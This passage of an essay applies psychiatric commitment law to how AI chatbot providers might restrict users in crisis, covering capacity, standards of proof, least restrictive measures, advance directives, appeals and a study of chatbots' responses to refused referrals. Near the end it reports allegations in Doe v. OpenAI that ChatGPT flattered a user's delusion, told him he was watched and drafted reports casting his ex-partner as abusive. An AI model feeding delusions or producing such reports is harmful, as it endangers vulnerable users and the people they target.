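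The hardest part of assessing capacity is usually deciding whether a person can "use or weigh" information. The man in Case B may be able to repeat every objection to his theory and explain why he rejects each one. He might be manic, or he might just be stubborn, as many sane inventors are. An assessor who thinks the theory is absurd may be tempted to treat his disagreement as proof that he cannot weigh the evidence.

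### The disability-rights objection

Many disability-rights advocates reject both kinds of test. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, states that disability can never justify depriving someone of liberty. The committee that monitors the treaty reads this as a complete ban on psychiatric detention, even where the law also requires that the person be dangerous. On this view, using predictions of harm to detain mentally ill people is discrimination, because states do not generally lock up people without a disability on the basis of an expert's prediction. The judges in *Lessard* had noticed the same inconsistency, and quoted the remark that no law would allow confining someone whom a sociologist thought 80% likely to commit a felony.

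In 2014 the committee also rejected capacity tests. It argued that officials use them mainly against disabled people, and that an outsider cannot assess the inner workings of another person's mind, as the tests require. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after offering support, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on their own view of the person's best interests.

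Some governments and international bodies read the disability convention differently. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors another treaty, accepts detention as a last resort to prevent serious harm, as long as the disability is not in itself the reason. When Australia and Norway ratified the convention, both declared that they understood it to permit compulsory treatment. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

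More fundamentally, a person's will and preferences can conflict. Someone who gives away her savings during a manic episode may have been careful with money all her life and may be horrified when she recovers. To respect her will, a friend has to decide which of her wishes to follow, and that is very hard without asking whether mania is distorting the latest one. A total ban therefore seems too strong.

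The objection does show that a diagnosis should carry no weight of its own. The psychiatrist George Szmukler and others have proposed replacing mental health law with a single law for all patients, under which doctors could intervene only when someone lacks capacity, whether because of psychosis, a head injury or a high fever. Northern Ireland passed a law of this kind in 2016, though only parts of it are in force. A provider can follow the same principle. If two users send equally alarming messages and one has mentioned having schizophrenia, the provider should require the same evidence before restricting either of them. Even a neutral rule may mostly affect disabled people, however, which can raise problems under discrimination law.

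### How sure the decision-maker must be

Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely after police arrested him for threatening her. He admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how strong the state's proof must be. It explained that a standard of proof "allocate[s] the risk of error" between the two sides. When two companies argue over money, a wrong decision is about equally bad either way, so the side with slightly better evidence wins. Wrongly committing someone harms that person more than wrongly releasing them harms the state, so the Court required clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt."

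Some simple algebra makes this idea more exact. Let p be the probability that a user is in danger. Let B be the benefit of restricting a user who really is in danger, and C the cost of restricting one who is not. A restriction then has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It does more good than harm only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

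If a wrongful restriction does as much harm as a rightful one does good, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%. The user loses the benefit of a rightful restriction when the provider fails to act, so a 75% threshold treats a wrongful restriction as three times as bad as a missed one. Lawyers often place clear and convincing evidence at around 75%, though courts do not put a number on it. The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91%.

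The formula also explains why a brief pause needs less proof than a long suspension. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour's pause does 1 unit of harm to a user who was never in danger and 9 units of good to a user who is. The provider may then act if the probability of danger is above 10%. Suppose a three-month suspension does 27 units of harm to a wrongly suspended user but no more good than the pause. The threshold is then 27/36, or 75%. If the suspension did three times as much good as the pause, the threshold would be 50%. A longer restriction therefore raises the threshold only when the harm grows faster than the benefit. This is probably usual, because a suicidal crisis often passes long before three months are up.

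B also depends on how likely the restriction is to work. Suppose a restriction does harm of size C to every user, including those in danger, and has a chance e of preventing a harm of size H. Then B is eH − C, and the threshold becomes C / (eH). If H is 20 and C is 3, a restriction that works half the time is justified only if the probability that the user is in danger is above 30%. If it works a fifth of the time, the probability must be above 75%. If it works a tenth of the time, the probability would have to be above 150%, which is impossible, so the provider should not restrict access even if it is certain that the user is in danger.

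When the possible harm is death, H can be so large that even a tiny probability satisfies the formula, and a provider could restrict anyone who sounded sad. This follows because the formula counts only harms and benefits and gives no special weight to a person's right to decide. A provider should therefore also require doubt about the user's capacity, however large the possible harm. It must also measure C by what the user loses, not by the price of a lost subscription.

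The Supreme Court gave several reasons for not requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt for commitment. It doubted that psychiatrists could ever be so certain, and it feared that many people who badly needed care would go without it. It also expected hospital staff, relatives and friends to notice if a commitment was a mistake. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the Court should have demanded the higher standard anyway. The last reason matters most for providers, because no nurse sees a suspended user every morning, and the user's friends may not know that the account existed. A wrongful suspension can therefore go unnoticed for much longer than a wrongful commitment. The delay adds to the harm, so providers need stronger evidence before suspending a user.

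### Conditions for a provider

A provider should first have to identify a serious harm: death, serious injury or a grave decline in health. *O'Connor* rules out confining people merely to give them a better life, and a provider should accept the same limit. Long hours of use, strange beliefs and a preference for software over human company are not enough. Financial loss is a harder case. The Supreme Court quoted an old Florida law under which a judge could declare someone incompetent if they were likely to "dissipate or lose his property or become the victim of designing persons." Modern law mostly deals with such losses through guardianship and capacity rules instead of detention. A provider could reasonably count ruinous spending as serious harm, but only where there are signs that illness is causing it.

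*Lessard* required the harm to be immediate, but English law does not. Whether harm is immediate matters to a provider mainly because immediate harm leaves no time to try warnings, offers of help or changes to the chatbot before restricting access. Mania can build up over weeks, which gives the provider time to try those steps. If they fail, the provider need not wait until the harm is immediate to restrict access.

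The evidence has to come from what this user has recently said or done. In 2020 the Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed a finding that a man with schizophrenia was dangerous. Prison Legal News reports that a doctor had testified that the man could not hold a job, lived with his family, and belonged to a group with an increased risk of suicide. By the same logic, a provider should not restrict a user because people of the same age or diagnosis are more likely to come to harm. But the story of Angela and Rene is a reason not to require an explicit threat. Several nights without sleep and a sudden run of reckless purchases can also count as recent conduct. How well software can recognise such signs is a separate question.

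The required cause of the danger has to change when the rule is applied to chatbots instead of hospitals. California requires that the danger result from a mental disorder, because a hospital can treat the disorder. A provider controls only its own product, so before restricting access it should have evidence that continued use is contributing to the danger. If a user is in despair because he has lost his job, and the chatbot is answering him sensibly, cutting off his access doesn't remove anything harmful. Without such evidence, the provider should impose only a brief pause that puts the user in touch with a person who can help.

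A provider should also need evidence that the user's capacity is in doubt. It cannot carry out a formal assessment, but its chatbot can state the risk plainly and ask the user to explain it in his own words. A reply that addresses the criticism suggests capacity, while one that treats every objection as part of a plot is evidence against it. This evidence is weak, since an annoyed user may refuse to answer, so it can support only a short restriction. A qualified person should talk to the user before a restriction lasts longer than a few days. *Winterwerp* similarly allows emergency detention before medical evidence is obtained.

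The more a restriction burdens the user, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Credible signs of danger may be enough for a brief pause, but a suspension of several weeks should require clear and convincing evidence on every point. Permanent closure could almost never qualify as protection, because under the rule in *O'Connor* the justification ends when the crisis does.

Finally, the restriction must be likely to help. Commitment law has largely assumed that confinement helps, because a locked ward keeps patients away from many dangers and has staff to look after them. Closing a chat window provides neither safeguard, so the provider should be able to explain how the restriction will reduce the danger, for example by stopping replies that feed a delusion, letting the user sleep, or bringing in someone who can help.

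### The two cases

The woman in Case A has spoken of a serious harm twice in three days, but she has mentioned no plan or time, so it is unclear whether the danger is immediate. Nothing suggests that the chatbot is making her worse or that she is unable to decide whether to talk to it. A suspension would therefore fail the tests of causation and capacity, and probably the test of whether it would help. A short pause with a call from a trained person could still pass, because it would burden her little and might help her a great deal. Without the call, the pause might have almost no chance of preventing harm, and then no degree of certainty about her danger would justify it.

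The man in Case B has made no threats, but his recent messages show that he is losing sleep and money. The causal link is much stronger than in Case A, because the chats keep him awake and may be reinforcing his belief. He is in less immediate danger, so the provider has time to try gentler steps. If he cannot take in plain criticism, a night-time limit for a few days would meet the conditions, since it would do him little harm if the provider had misjudged him. A three-month suspension would not meet them, because nobody has examined him.

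Commitment law would probably rank these two in the opposite order. In California, the woman's statements might well give the police grounds to detain her for 72 hours. The man would not be committed under *Lessard*, and he is not clearly gravely disabled, although English doctors might detain him for his health. A hospital needs to know which of them is in greater danger, but a provider also needs to know whether its chatbot is contributing to that danger, and the evidence of that is stronger for the man.

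## Choosing the least restrictive measure

A provider with good grounds for protecting a user must still choose how, with options ranging from showing a crisis-line number to closing the account. Courts that commit patients face a similar choice. They apply a rule called least restrictive means, under which the state may limit a liberty no more than its protective aim requires.

### From teachers to patients

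American courts first applied this reasoning to free speech and association. In 1958 Arkansas passed a law requiring every teacher in a state school or college to list every organisation they had belonged to or supported in the past five years. B. T. Shelton, who had taught in Little Rock for 25 years and belonged to the NAACP, a civil-rights group, refused and lost his job. In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a state may look into its teachers' fitness. But it struck down the law because many of the memberships teachers had to list had nothing to do with teaching, and a state may not "broadly stifle fundamental personal liberties when the end can be more narrowly achieved."

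Six years later a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a psychiatric patient. A policeman had found Catherine Lake, aged 60, wandering in Washington, D.C. Doctors diagnosed a brain disease that left her forgetful and confused, and a court committed her to St. Elizabeths, a mental hospital. Nobody thought she would attack anyone or hurt herself on purpose. But she wandered, and once went missing from the hospital for about 32 hours and came back with a minor injury.

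In *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), the D.C. Circuit held by five votes to four that when a patient is a danger only to herself, the loss of liberty "should not go beyond what is necessary." The majority relied on a new local law that let judges order treatment outside a hospital. They told the trial judge to consider milder measures, such as an identity card so that the police could take Mrs Lake home, nurse visits, day care or foster care. The government had to look for these alternatives because she could not find out what existed. Warren Burger, dissenting, called it "unmitigated folly" to turn her loose on the streets with or without an identity tag.

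Although Mrs Lake had won her appeal, the search for a less restrictive alternative failed and she stayed in the hospital. In his 1967 ruling for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Leonard Walsh found that she needed constant supervision, which ruled out an identification card, day care and help from neighbours. A hospital employee had looked for other places and found none, and public funds would not cover a private nursing home with comparable supervision. Money was not the only obstacle, because Walsh thought that any suitable home would also have had to lock her in.

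Other patients ran into the same problem. In *Least Restrictive Alternative Revisited*, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum recounts how lower courts in the 1970s used the rule to move patients out of state hospitals and ordered some states to fund community care. The Supreme Court did not want judges to set state budgets, and in 1982 it undercut the constitutional argument for such orders.

The idea of choosing the least restrictive measure returned in disability law with *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999). L.C. voluntarily entered a psychiatric unit in Georgia in May 1992. A year later her treatment team agreed that she could live in the community, but the state did not place her there until February 1996. The Supreme Court held that keeping people in institutions without justification is discrimination. Under the ruling, a state must provide a community placement if its own professionals consider it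 appropriate, the patient does not object, and the state can reasonably accommodate it, given its resources and other patients' needs. Four justices added that a waiting list could satisfy the law if it moved at a reasonable pace. Appelbaum doubted that the ruling would create many new services.

English law has a similar rule with the same kind of weakness. Under section 1(6) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone acting for a person who lacks capacity must first consider whether a less restrictive course would achieve the purpose "as effectively." In *N v ACCG and others* (2017), the parents of N, a profoundly disabled man in his twenties, wanted him to visit the family home, but the health service would not pay for the extra carers he would need. The UK Supreme Court held that a judge deciding for N could choose only between the "available options", as N would have had to if he had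 capacity, and could not order anyone to fund another.

### What the rule requires of a provider

A provider would need a serious harm to prevent and a measure likely to prevent it. It would also have to look for milder measures that would work, and compare what the user would lose under each. If the aim is to let the man in Case B sleep, the relevant limit is on night-time use, not on how much he may type at noon.

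A provider that read "as effectively" literally could defeat the purpose of the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a night-time limit would save 40 of 100 users like him from serious harm and a month's suspension would save 42. Because the limit is slightly less effective, the provider could always choose the suspension. It should instead ask whether protecting two more people justifies shutting all 100 out for a month. Sometimes a more restrictive measure will pass that test. The Medical Protection Society, which advises doctors, says that a patient's best interests may occasionally require an option that is not the least restrictive.

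Judge Walsh could not build a nursing home, but a software company can usually add a night-time limit, so providers have less excuse than he did for finding no alternative. "Available" should include any measure the provider could reasonably build, and a company that has built only a warning and a ban should not be able to argue that nothing milder than a ban existed. The provider should also have to look for alternatives, for the reason the D.C. Circuit gave in Mrs Lake's case, since users cannot know what engineers could switch off. Some alternatives cost a lot, especially trained staff who can contact a user at three in the morning. Companies will probably plead limited resources, as Georgia did, but a company that profits from the product has a weaker case than a state dividing a fixed budget among patients.

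### The measures in order

The table lists the measures roughly from least to most burdensome. The second column gives the harm each measure could prevent if it worked.

| Measure | What it could prevent | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how the chatbot responds | Replies that feed a delusion or make suicide seem reasonable | Little, though some users will miss the old tone |
| Crisis information | Not knowing where to find help | A moment's reading; repetition can feel like a brush-off |
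| Break reminders | Losing track of time | A brief interruption |
| Switching off memory or a persona | False beliefs carrying over from chat to chat; a growing sense that the chatbot is a partner | Having to explain everything again; the loss of a familiar companion |
| Time limits | Lost sleep and very long sessions | No conversation at hours when nobody else is awake |
| Alerting a contact the user has chosen | A crisis that nobody close to the user knows about | Privacy, and possibly trust in the contact |
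| A short pause | More harmful replies while someone reaches the user | Being cut off at a bad moment |
| Suspension with access to saved data | Weeks of harmful use | The companion or tool, but not past chats and files |
| Closing the account | Further use of that account, though not of a rival product | Everything, including saved work unless the user can export it |

Which measure is least restrictive depends on the user. *The Least Restrictive Alternative in the Postinstitutional Era* reports that in two large communities in Ohio and Massachusetts, the least restrictive alternative rule had come to mean treatment anywhere except the state hospital. Officials judged how restrictive a placement was only by its setting, and ignored what patients needed and how good each place was. A provider would make a similar mistake by assuming that switching off a feature is always less restrictive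 than a suspension.

Switching off memory and persona features, for example, could help a user who has begun to believe the chatbot is a person. Fraser and colleagues explain that expressions of affection, memory of personal details and a consistent personality strengthen the impression that someone is there. But a lonely user may value these same features most. In a study by Meng and colleagues, 12 of the 45 people with cognitive impairment used chatbots for emotional companionship, mainly those who had mild impairment or lived alone. A widow who has talked to the same character every evening for two years might prefer a week's suspension to a companion that no longer remembers her.

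Telling a relative may also intrude more than pausing access for an hour, because the disclosure cannot be undone and the relative may be part of the reason the user is suicidal. The intrusion is much smaller if the user chose the contact. Even changing the chatbot's replies can be a serious imposition if the provider hides the change, because users cannot object to steering they don't know about.

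Under the rule, a provider may skip any measure it has reason to think is unlikely to work, so it doesn't have to try every measure in turn. For example, if a user is about to act on a suicide plan, a break reminder would waste time.

### When a user refuses help

Crisis information places almost no burden on the user, so it is the obvious first response to the woman in Case A. But it helps only if she uses it, and only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them crisis-line details after they look up suicide. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user turns the suggestion down.

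Researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each began with one of 15 statements at three levels of severity, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

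All 17 chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in their first reply. They differed widely in how long they persisted when the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. When the user stated an intention to act rather than a passive wish to be dead, chatbots kept recommending help for only 1.26 more refusals, but their odds of returning to the subject during the history talk were about ten times higher. The study included two versions of five of the chatbots, and the newer version always stopped recommending help sooner.

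When users refused a referral, the four Claude models rarely repeated it but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. When a user turned down crisis lines and said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." A frightened person may find that comforting, but it could also make calling anyone else seem less necessary.

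Of 8,818 chatbot replies urging the user to get help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them. Courses that train laypeople to help someone in a suicidal crisis teach them to find out what is stopping the person and deal with it. One user may be afraid that a crisis line will send the police, while another may be unable to call because they share a bedroom. Neither learns anything from seeing a crisis line's number again. A provider can hardly claim that mild measures have failed and that it must now cut the user off if its chatbot has never asked what is stopping them from getting help.

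The study could not show which response protects people, because the simulated user was a script that refused in the same words whatever the chatbot wrote. Nepal and colleagues also tested the models directly, without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add. But the results show that an offer of help in the first reply is a poor guide to the rest of the conversation.

### Limits that users set in advance

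A restriction is easier to justify if the user asked for it. A psychiatric advance directive is a practical version of Dworkin's idea that people might agree to restraint beforehand. Patients write one while well to say how others should treat them if they later become too ill to decide. Such directives go back to the "psychiatric will" that Thomas Szasz proposed in 1982, according to *Advance Statements for Black African and Caribbean people (AdStAC)*. Szasz wanted patients to be able to refuse coercion, but patients can also use a directive to request help.

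*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of psychiatric advance directives in Lyon, Paris and Marseille. The 394 participants had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and all had been admitted to hospital against their will in the previous year. Half received a directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, a person with experience of mental illness who is employed to support others. The other half received their usual care and information about directives. Over the next year, 27.0% of the first group and 39.9% of the second had a compulsory admission, a difference of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 22).

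The total number of people admitted differed much less between the groups, with 70 in the directive group and 79 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 79 in the control group had at least one compulsory admission, whereas 17 of the 70 in the directive group had only voluntary ones. The programme may have worked partly by persuading people to go into hospital voluntarily.

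The written directive probably does not explain the whole effect. Only 107 of the 196 people in the directive group completed one, and it was followed in a crisis in only 22 cases. Yet about 25 fewer people had compulsory admissions than the control group's rate would predict. Talking to the peer worker may have helped even if no one later read the directive. The groups also differed slightly at the start, though the analysis adjusted for differences in age, diagnosis and severity, and everyone knew who was in which group.

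Earlier trials had mixed results. *Advance statements in mental healthcare* cites a pooled analysis in which crisis planning reduced compulsory admissions by 25%. In England, a first trial of joint crisis plans, which patients agree with their care teams, reduced compulsory treatment, but a larger one did not. *Advance decision-making in mental health* suggests that clinicians' involvement explains the difference. A senior nurse whom most of the teams knew led the planning in the first trial, but many clinicians did not engage in the second. In the Netherlands, Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues (2014) tested plans that patients wrote with an advocate or with a clinician (*Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits*). *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem* reports that a trial of these two approaches found no effect on admissions or emergency visits, but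 argues that such trials cannot distinguish an ineffective plan from poor delivery. On balance, directives probably reduce compulsory admission when somebody helps the patient write one and staff take it seriously.

In a French study, 7% of the control group, who knew about advance directives and were free to write one, did so, compared with 55% of those who were offered a helper. This suggests that a settings page may not be enough to get users to record their wishes in advance. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a London health trust that recruited senior mental health professionals to help patients write similar documents. A chatbot could do some of this work by asking a user, while they are well, what tends to go wrong and what they would want done about it.

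Besides limiting night-time use, a user with bipolar disorder could list the signs of an approaching episode and name a sister for the provider to contact, much as some patients carry crisis cards with the names of people they trust. The provider would also have to decide how easily the user can undo these choices. If he can lift a limit with one click in the middle of the night, it is almost useless, but if he cannot lift it for a year, the provider would be overruling a competent person who has changed his mind. A delay of a day or two seems a fair compromise, because a passing impulse, unlike a settled decision, will often fade in that time. Gamblers who ask a casino to bar them accept a similar delay, usually a much longer one.

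Advance limits will miss many of the people who need them, because someone in a first manic episode has had no reason to make a plan. Everyone in the French trial had already been through a compulsory admission and knew what they were planning for.

### Choosing for the two cases

For the woman in Case A, the provider should start with crisis information and a chatbot that can follow up if she declines it. The chatbot should ask whether she has a plan, ask what puts her off calling, and suggest an alternative that fits her reason, such as a text service if she cannot talk aloud. It should also invite her to name someone she would be willing to tell.

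Her second message would be enough for a pause under California's proposed law, but not by itself under the rule of least restrictive means. A refusal of help is not enough by itself either, since people in crisis often refuse at first. A plan, a time or a method close at hand would justify a short pause with a call from a trained person. The provider should not tell her family without her agreement unless her life is in immediate danger and the provider has no better way to reach her. If she talks to someone and the danger passes, the chatbot can stop repeating the number.

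For the man in Case B, the provider should stop the flattery and switch off the chatbot's memory of his discovery, so that new chats do not begin by treating the theory as established. It should tell him it has done both. If that fails, the provider could limit his use from midnight to seven. A daily cap on hours would be worse, because he could still use all his hours at night.

If he gets round the limit by opening a second account, a suspension may be no more effective, since he could evade it the same way. A suspension of a few days becomes reasonable if the chatbot keeps endorsing the theory despite the corrections and his losses are growing. He should keep access to his notes throughout, because he may need them to show somebody his figures. The provider should contact his sister only if he has named her. If he stays offline at night and can calmly discuss the objections to his theory,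 the provider should lift the limit, even if he is still sure he is right.

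## Notice, review and appeal

A provider might limit a user to daytime chats because he has been typing all night, without knowing that he is a hospital porter who works the night shift and sleeps every afternoon. He could correct the mistake in one sentence if the provider told him the reason for the limit and somebody read his reply.

Notice, review and appeal exist largely to catch such mistakes. They also limit the damage that one stubborn or self-interested person can do, such as the superintendent who kept refusing to release Kenneth Donaldson. They matter even when the first decision was right, because a user who already suspects that powerful people want to silence him will take an unexplained ban as proof.

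Every safeguard takes time and money, and a user in real danger may come to harm while the provider deliberates. American courts usually use a test from a disability benefits case to decide how much procedure the government owes someone.

### George Eldridge's benefits

George Eldridge began receiving disability benefits in 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatrist, and told him that it thought his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He disputed one point by letter, and the agency stopped the payments. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, but he argued that he was entitled to one first, because the Constitution forbids the government to take away liberty or property without "due process of law."

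In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an agency did not have to hold a hearing before it stopped a man's disability benefits. The Court first considered what Eldridge stood to lose. He might wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing, but he would get all the money back if he won. Disability benefits were also not based on financial need, unlike welfare payments, which the Court had ruled in 1970 that officials could not stop without first holding a hearing. The Court then considered how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, and how much a further safeguard would help. It thought a hearing would add little, because these decisions rested mostly on medical reports that doctors could submit in writing. Finally, it considered the government's interest, including the cost of extra hearings and of continuing to pay people who would later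 lose.

The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions one counted. A chatbot provider could exploit the same ambiguity by publishing the share of all its restrictions that it later reversed, which would make it look accurate as long as few people appealed.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped, and all had to sleep in one bed. Someone deciding from a distance, like a provider, can easily underestimate what a person stands to lose.

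Applying the test to chatbots leads to a different result than in Eldridge's case, because a user can't recover the conversation she needed last night the way he could recover his money. A chance to reply is also more useful, because the user often knows the fact that would settle the matter, such as whether she meant what she typed or was quoting a song. In an emergency, the danger of waiting is a good reason to act before hearing from the user, but it doesn't justify refusing to hear from her afterwards.

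A rough calculation shows why longer restrictions deserve more procedure. Let r be the share of restrictions that are mistaken, s the share of those mistakes that a reviewer catches, and k the cost of one review. Correcting one mistake then costs:

k / (r × s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review costs $25, that 20% of restrictions are mistaken, and that reviewers catch half of the mistakes. Each correction then costs $250. That is cheap for sparing someone a month without access, but probably too much for sparing them a ten-minute interruption. If half of the restrictions were mistaken, each correction would cost only $100, so human review is easier to justify when the software makes more mistakes.

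The law professor Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the Court's approach was too concerned with costs and accuracy and neglected people's dignity. He had a point, since a user may reasonably want to be heard even if his answer is unlikely to change the result. Reading one short reply also takes a provider very little effort.

### When a doctor can decide

Larry Jones was serving a sentence for robbery in Nebraska when he set fire to his mattress in solitary confinement and burned himself badly. The state later moved him to a mental hospital under a law that required only a doctor's or psychologist's finding that he was mentally ill and could not be treated properly in prison. In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the transfer put his liberty at stake even though he was a convicted prisoner, because it labelled him mentally ill and subjected him to compulsory treatment.

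The state therefore had to give him written notice, time to prepare, and a hearing at which he could see the evidence, speak, call witnesses and usually question those against him. An independent person had to decide and give written reasons, though that person could work for the prison or hospital. Four justices would have guaranteed him a lawyer. Justice Powell, whose vote decided the point, required independent help but thought a mental-health professional could provide it. Nebraska argued that the question was medical, but the Court replied that the subtlety of psychiatric diagnosis was a reason to hold a hearing.

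A year earlier, in *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the Court had accepted much weaker safeguards for children. Georgia had removed J.R. from his parents when he was three months old and put him in a mental hospital when he was seven, after he had lived in seven foster homes. The Court held that the state did not need a judge or a formal hearing to admit a child at the request of his parents or guardian. A staff doctor could decide after interviewing the child and looking into his background, provided that the doctor was neutral and free to refuse. Someone similarly independent had to review periodically whether the child still needed to stay. The Court doubted that lawyers' arguments would improve a medical judgement, and it wanted psychiatrists to spend their time with patients instead of at hearings.

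*Parham* appeals to providers because a clinician who talks to a user for half an hour will probably learn more than a panel that reads printed transcripts. But the Court relied on evidence that Georgia's hospital staff had acted neutrally. A moderator whose employer fears a lawsuit, or wants to keep a paying customer, is not neutral in the same way. Adult users also have no one acting in the role of a parent.

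England relies on regular outside review of psychiatric detention. A patient detained for up to 28 days for assessment can apply to a tribunal within the first 14 days, and the tribunal must hear the case within a week of the application. Patients detained longer for treatment can apply once in each period of detention. If they do not, the hospital must refer the case at set intervals, because some people are too ill or too discouraged to apply. A judge, a psychiatrist and a third member with relevant experience hear the case and must discharge the patient unless the evidence shows that the grounds for detention still exist.

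The tribunal considers the patient's condition on the day of the hearing, not whether the original detention was lawful. For a restricted user, both the original decision and the current need for the restriction matter, because a provider may have been right to impose a restriction but have no reason to continue it a few days later.

European human rights law also gives patients a right to be heard. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the medical grounds for detaining Frits Winterwerp but still found against the Netherlands, because the courts that kept renewing his detention had never notified or heard him.

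### Why the Constitution does not help a suspended user

American due process binds governments, not private companies. In 1971 a power company in York, Pennsylvania, cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity over bills it claimed she had not paid. She argued that it owed her notice and a hearing, but in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974) the Supreme Court rejected her claim because the company was private, even though the state licensed and closely regulated it. Four years later, in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft*, the Court ruled that before cutting off customers, a city-owned power company had to tell them how to dispute a bill and let them talk to an employee who could correct a mistake.

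A chatbot provider is in the same position as the Pennsylvania company, so *Mathews*, *Vitek* and *Parham* give a suspended user no constitutional claim against it. The cases are still useful for working out what would be fair.

### What may bind a provider anyway

A user's rights to notice and appeal depend first on the contract, which the provider wrote. Twitter's terms once let it suspend an account for any reason or none, and in *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021) a California appeal court dismissed a banned journalist's claims, partly because a federal law protects platforms' decisions about what they publish. Courts have not yet settled how far that law covers chatbots. European consumer law is stricter, and a term may be unfair if it lets a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless the business has serious grounds. Danger to the user might count as serious grounds,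 but it would not clearly excuse the company from explaining its decision. A provider could also write a right of appeal into its terms, which users could then try to enforce.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires much more of the services it covers. Since February 2024, a company that stores material for its users has generally had to give reasons when it suspends an account because the user's material is illegal or breaks its terms. It must state the facts, how long the suspension lasts, whether software made the decision, and how the user can challenge it. Online platforms above a certain size must also accept complaints for at least six months, and may not leave the decision on them to software alone. A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to a certified outside body, usually free or for a small fee, but its decision does not bind the platform.

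This probably does not help a suspended chatbot user, because the law defines an online platform as a service that stores users' material and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot is not public. A companion app where people publish characters for others to use looks more like a platform, at least for that part of the service. The duty to give reasons covers storage services more broadly and might apply to saved chats. If the European Commission treats ChatGPT's search function as a very large search engine, the provider would have to assess risks to the public, but that status would not by itself give users the platforms' complaint system.

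Another gap is that these rights concern only material that is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The man in Case B has written nothing illegal and may have broken no rule. A provider that restricts him because he seems manic could therefore argue that it owes him no reasons, even though it would owe them to a suspected spammer.

European data-protection law may fill some of this gap. It gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually give their view, contest the decision and have a human review it. A ten-minute pause probably does not affect anyone significantly enough for the right to apply, but a month without an AI companion might. The rule is stricter for health data, which arguably includes suicide-risk scores. A company may base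 a fully automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

A company can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in the decisions had been little more than symbolic.

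The Santa Clara Principles, which civil-liberties groups and academics published in 2018 and revised in 2021, are voluntary. They ask companies to publish figures on the accounts they suspend, to tell each user which rule they broke and how the company found out, and to let users appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision. Users should be able to read the notice even after they lose the account, which a company that usually contacts users through its app may overlook.

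Meta is among the companies that have endorsed the voluntary principles, but they did little for Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman who lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on Canadian news reports, reports that Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken, closed her appeal within minutes and barred her from making another. She then paid for a subscription because she expected human support, but got another chatbot. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was a mistake, but SmarterArticles also notes that Meta's chief of global affairs estimated in January 2025 that one or two in every ten of the company's content removals might have been mistakes.

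### *Doe v. OpenAI*

In 2026 a dispute over one ChatGPT account raised nearly all of these problems. Most of what is publicly known comes from one side. Edelson PC, the Raines' law firm, filed its *Complaint* (2026) in San Francisco for a woman called Jane Doe. It concerns her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. Doe had not seen his chat logs, but she explains in *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026) that she knew about many of his chats because he sent them to her or copied her on his e-mails to OpenAI.

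The man sounds a lot like the one in Case B. After months of heavy use, he believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that powerful forces were watching him and rated him "level 10 in sanity." When Doe urged him in July 2025 to see a mental-health professional, he replied that nobody he had met was qualified to judge his work. He also had ChatGPT write psychological reports that portrayed Doe as abusive, and he sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

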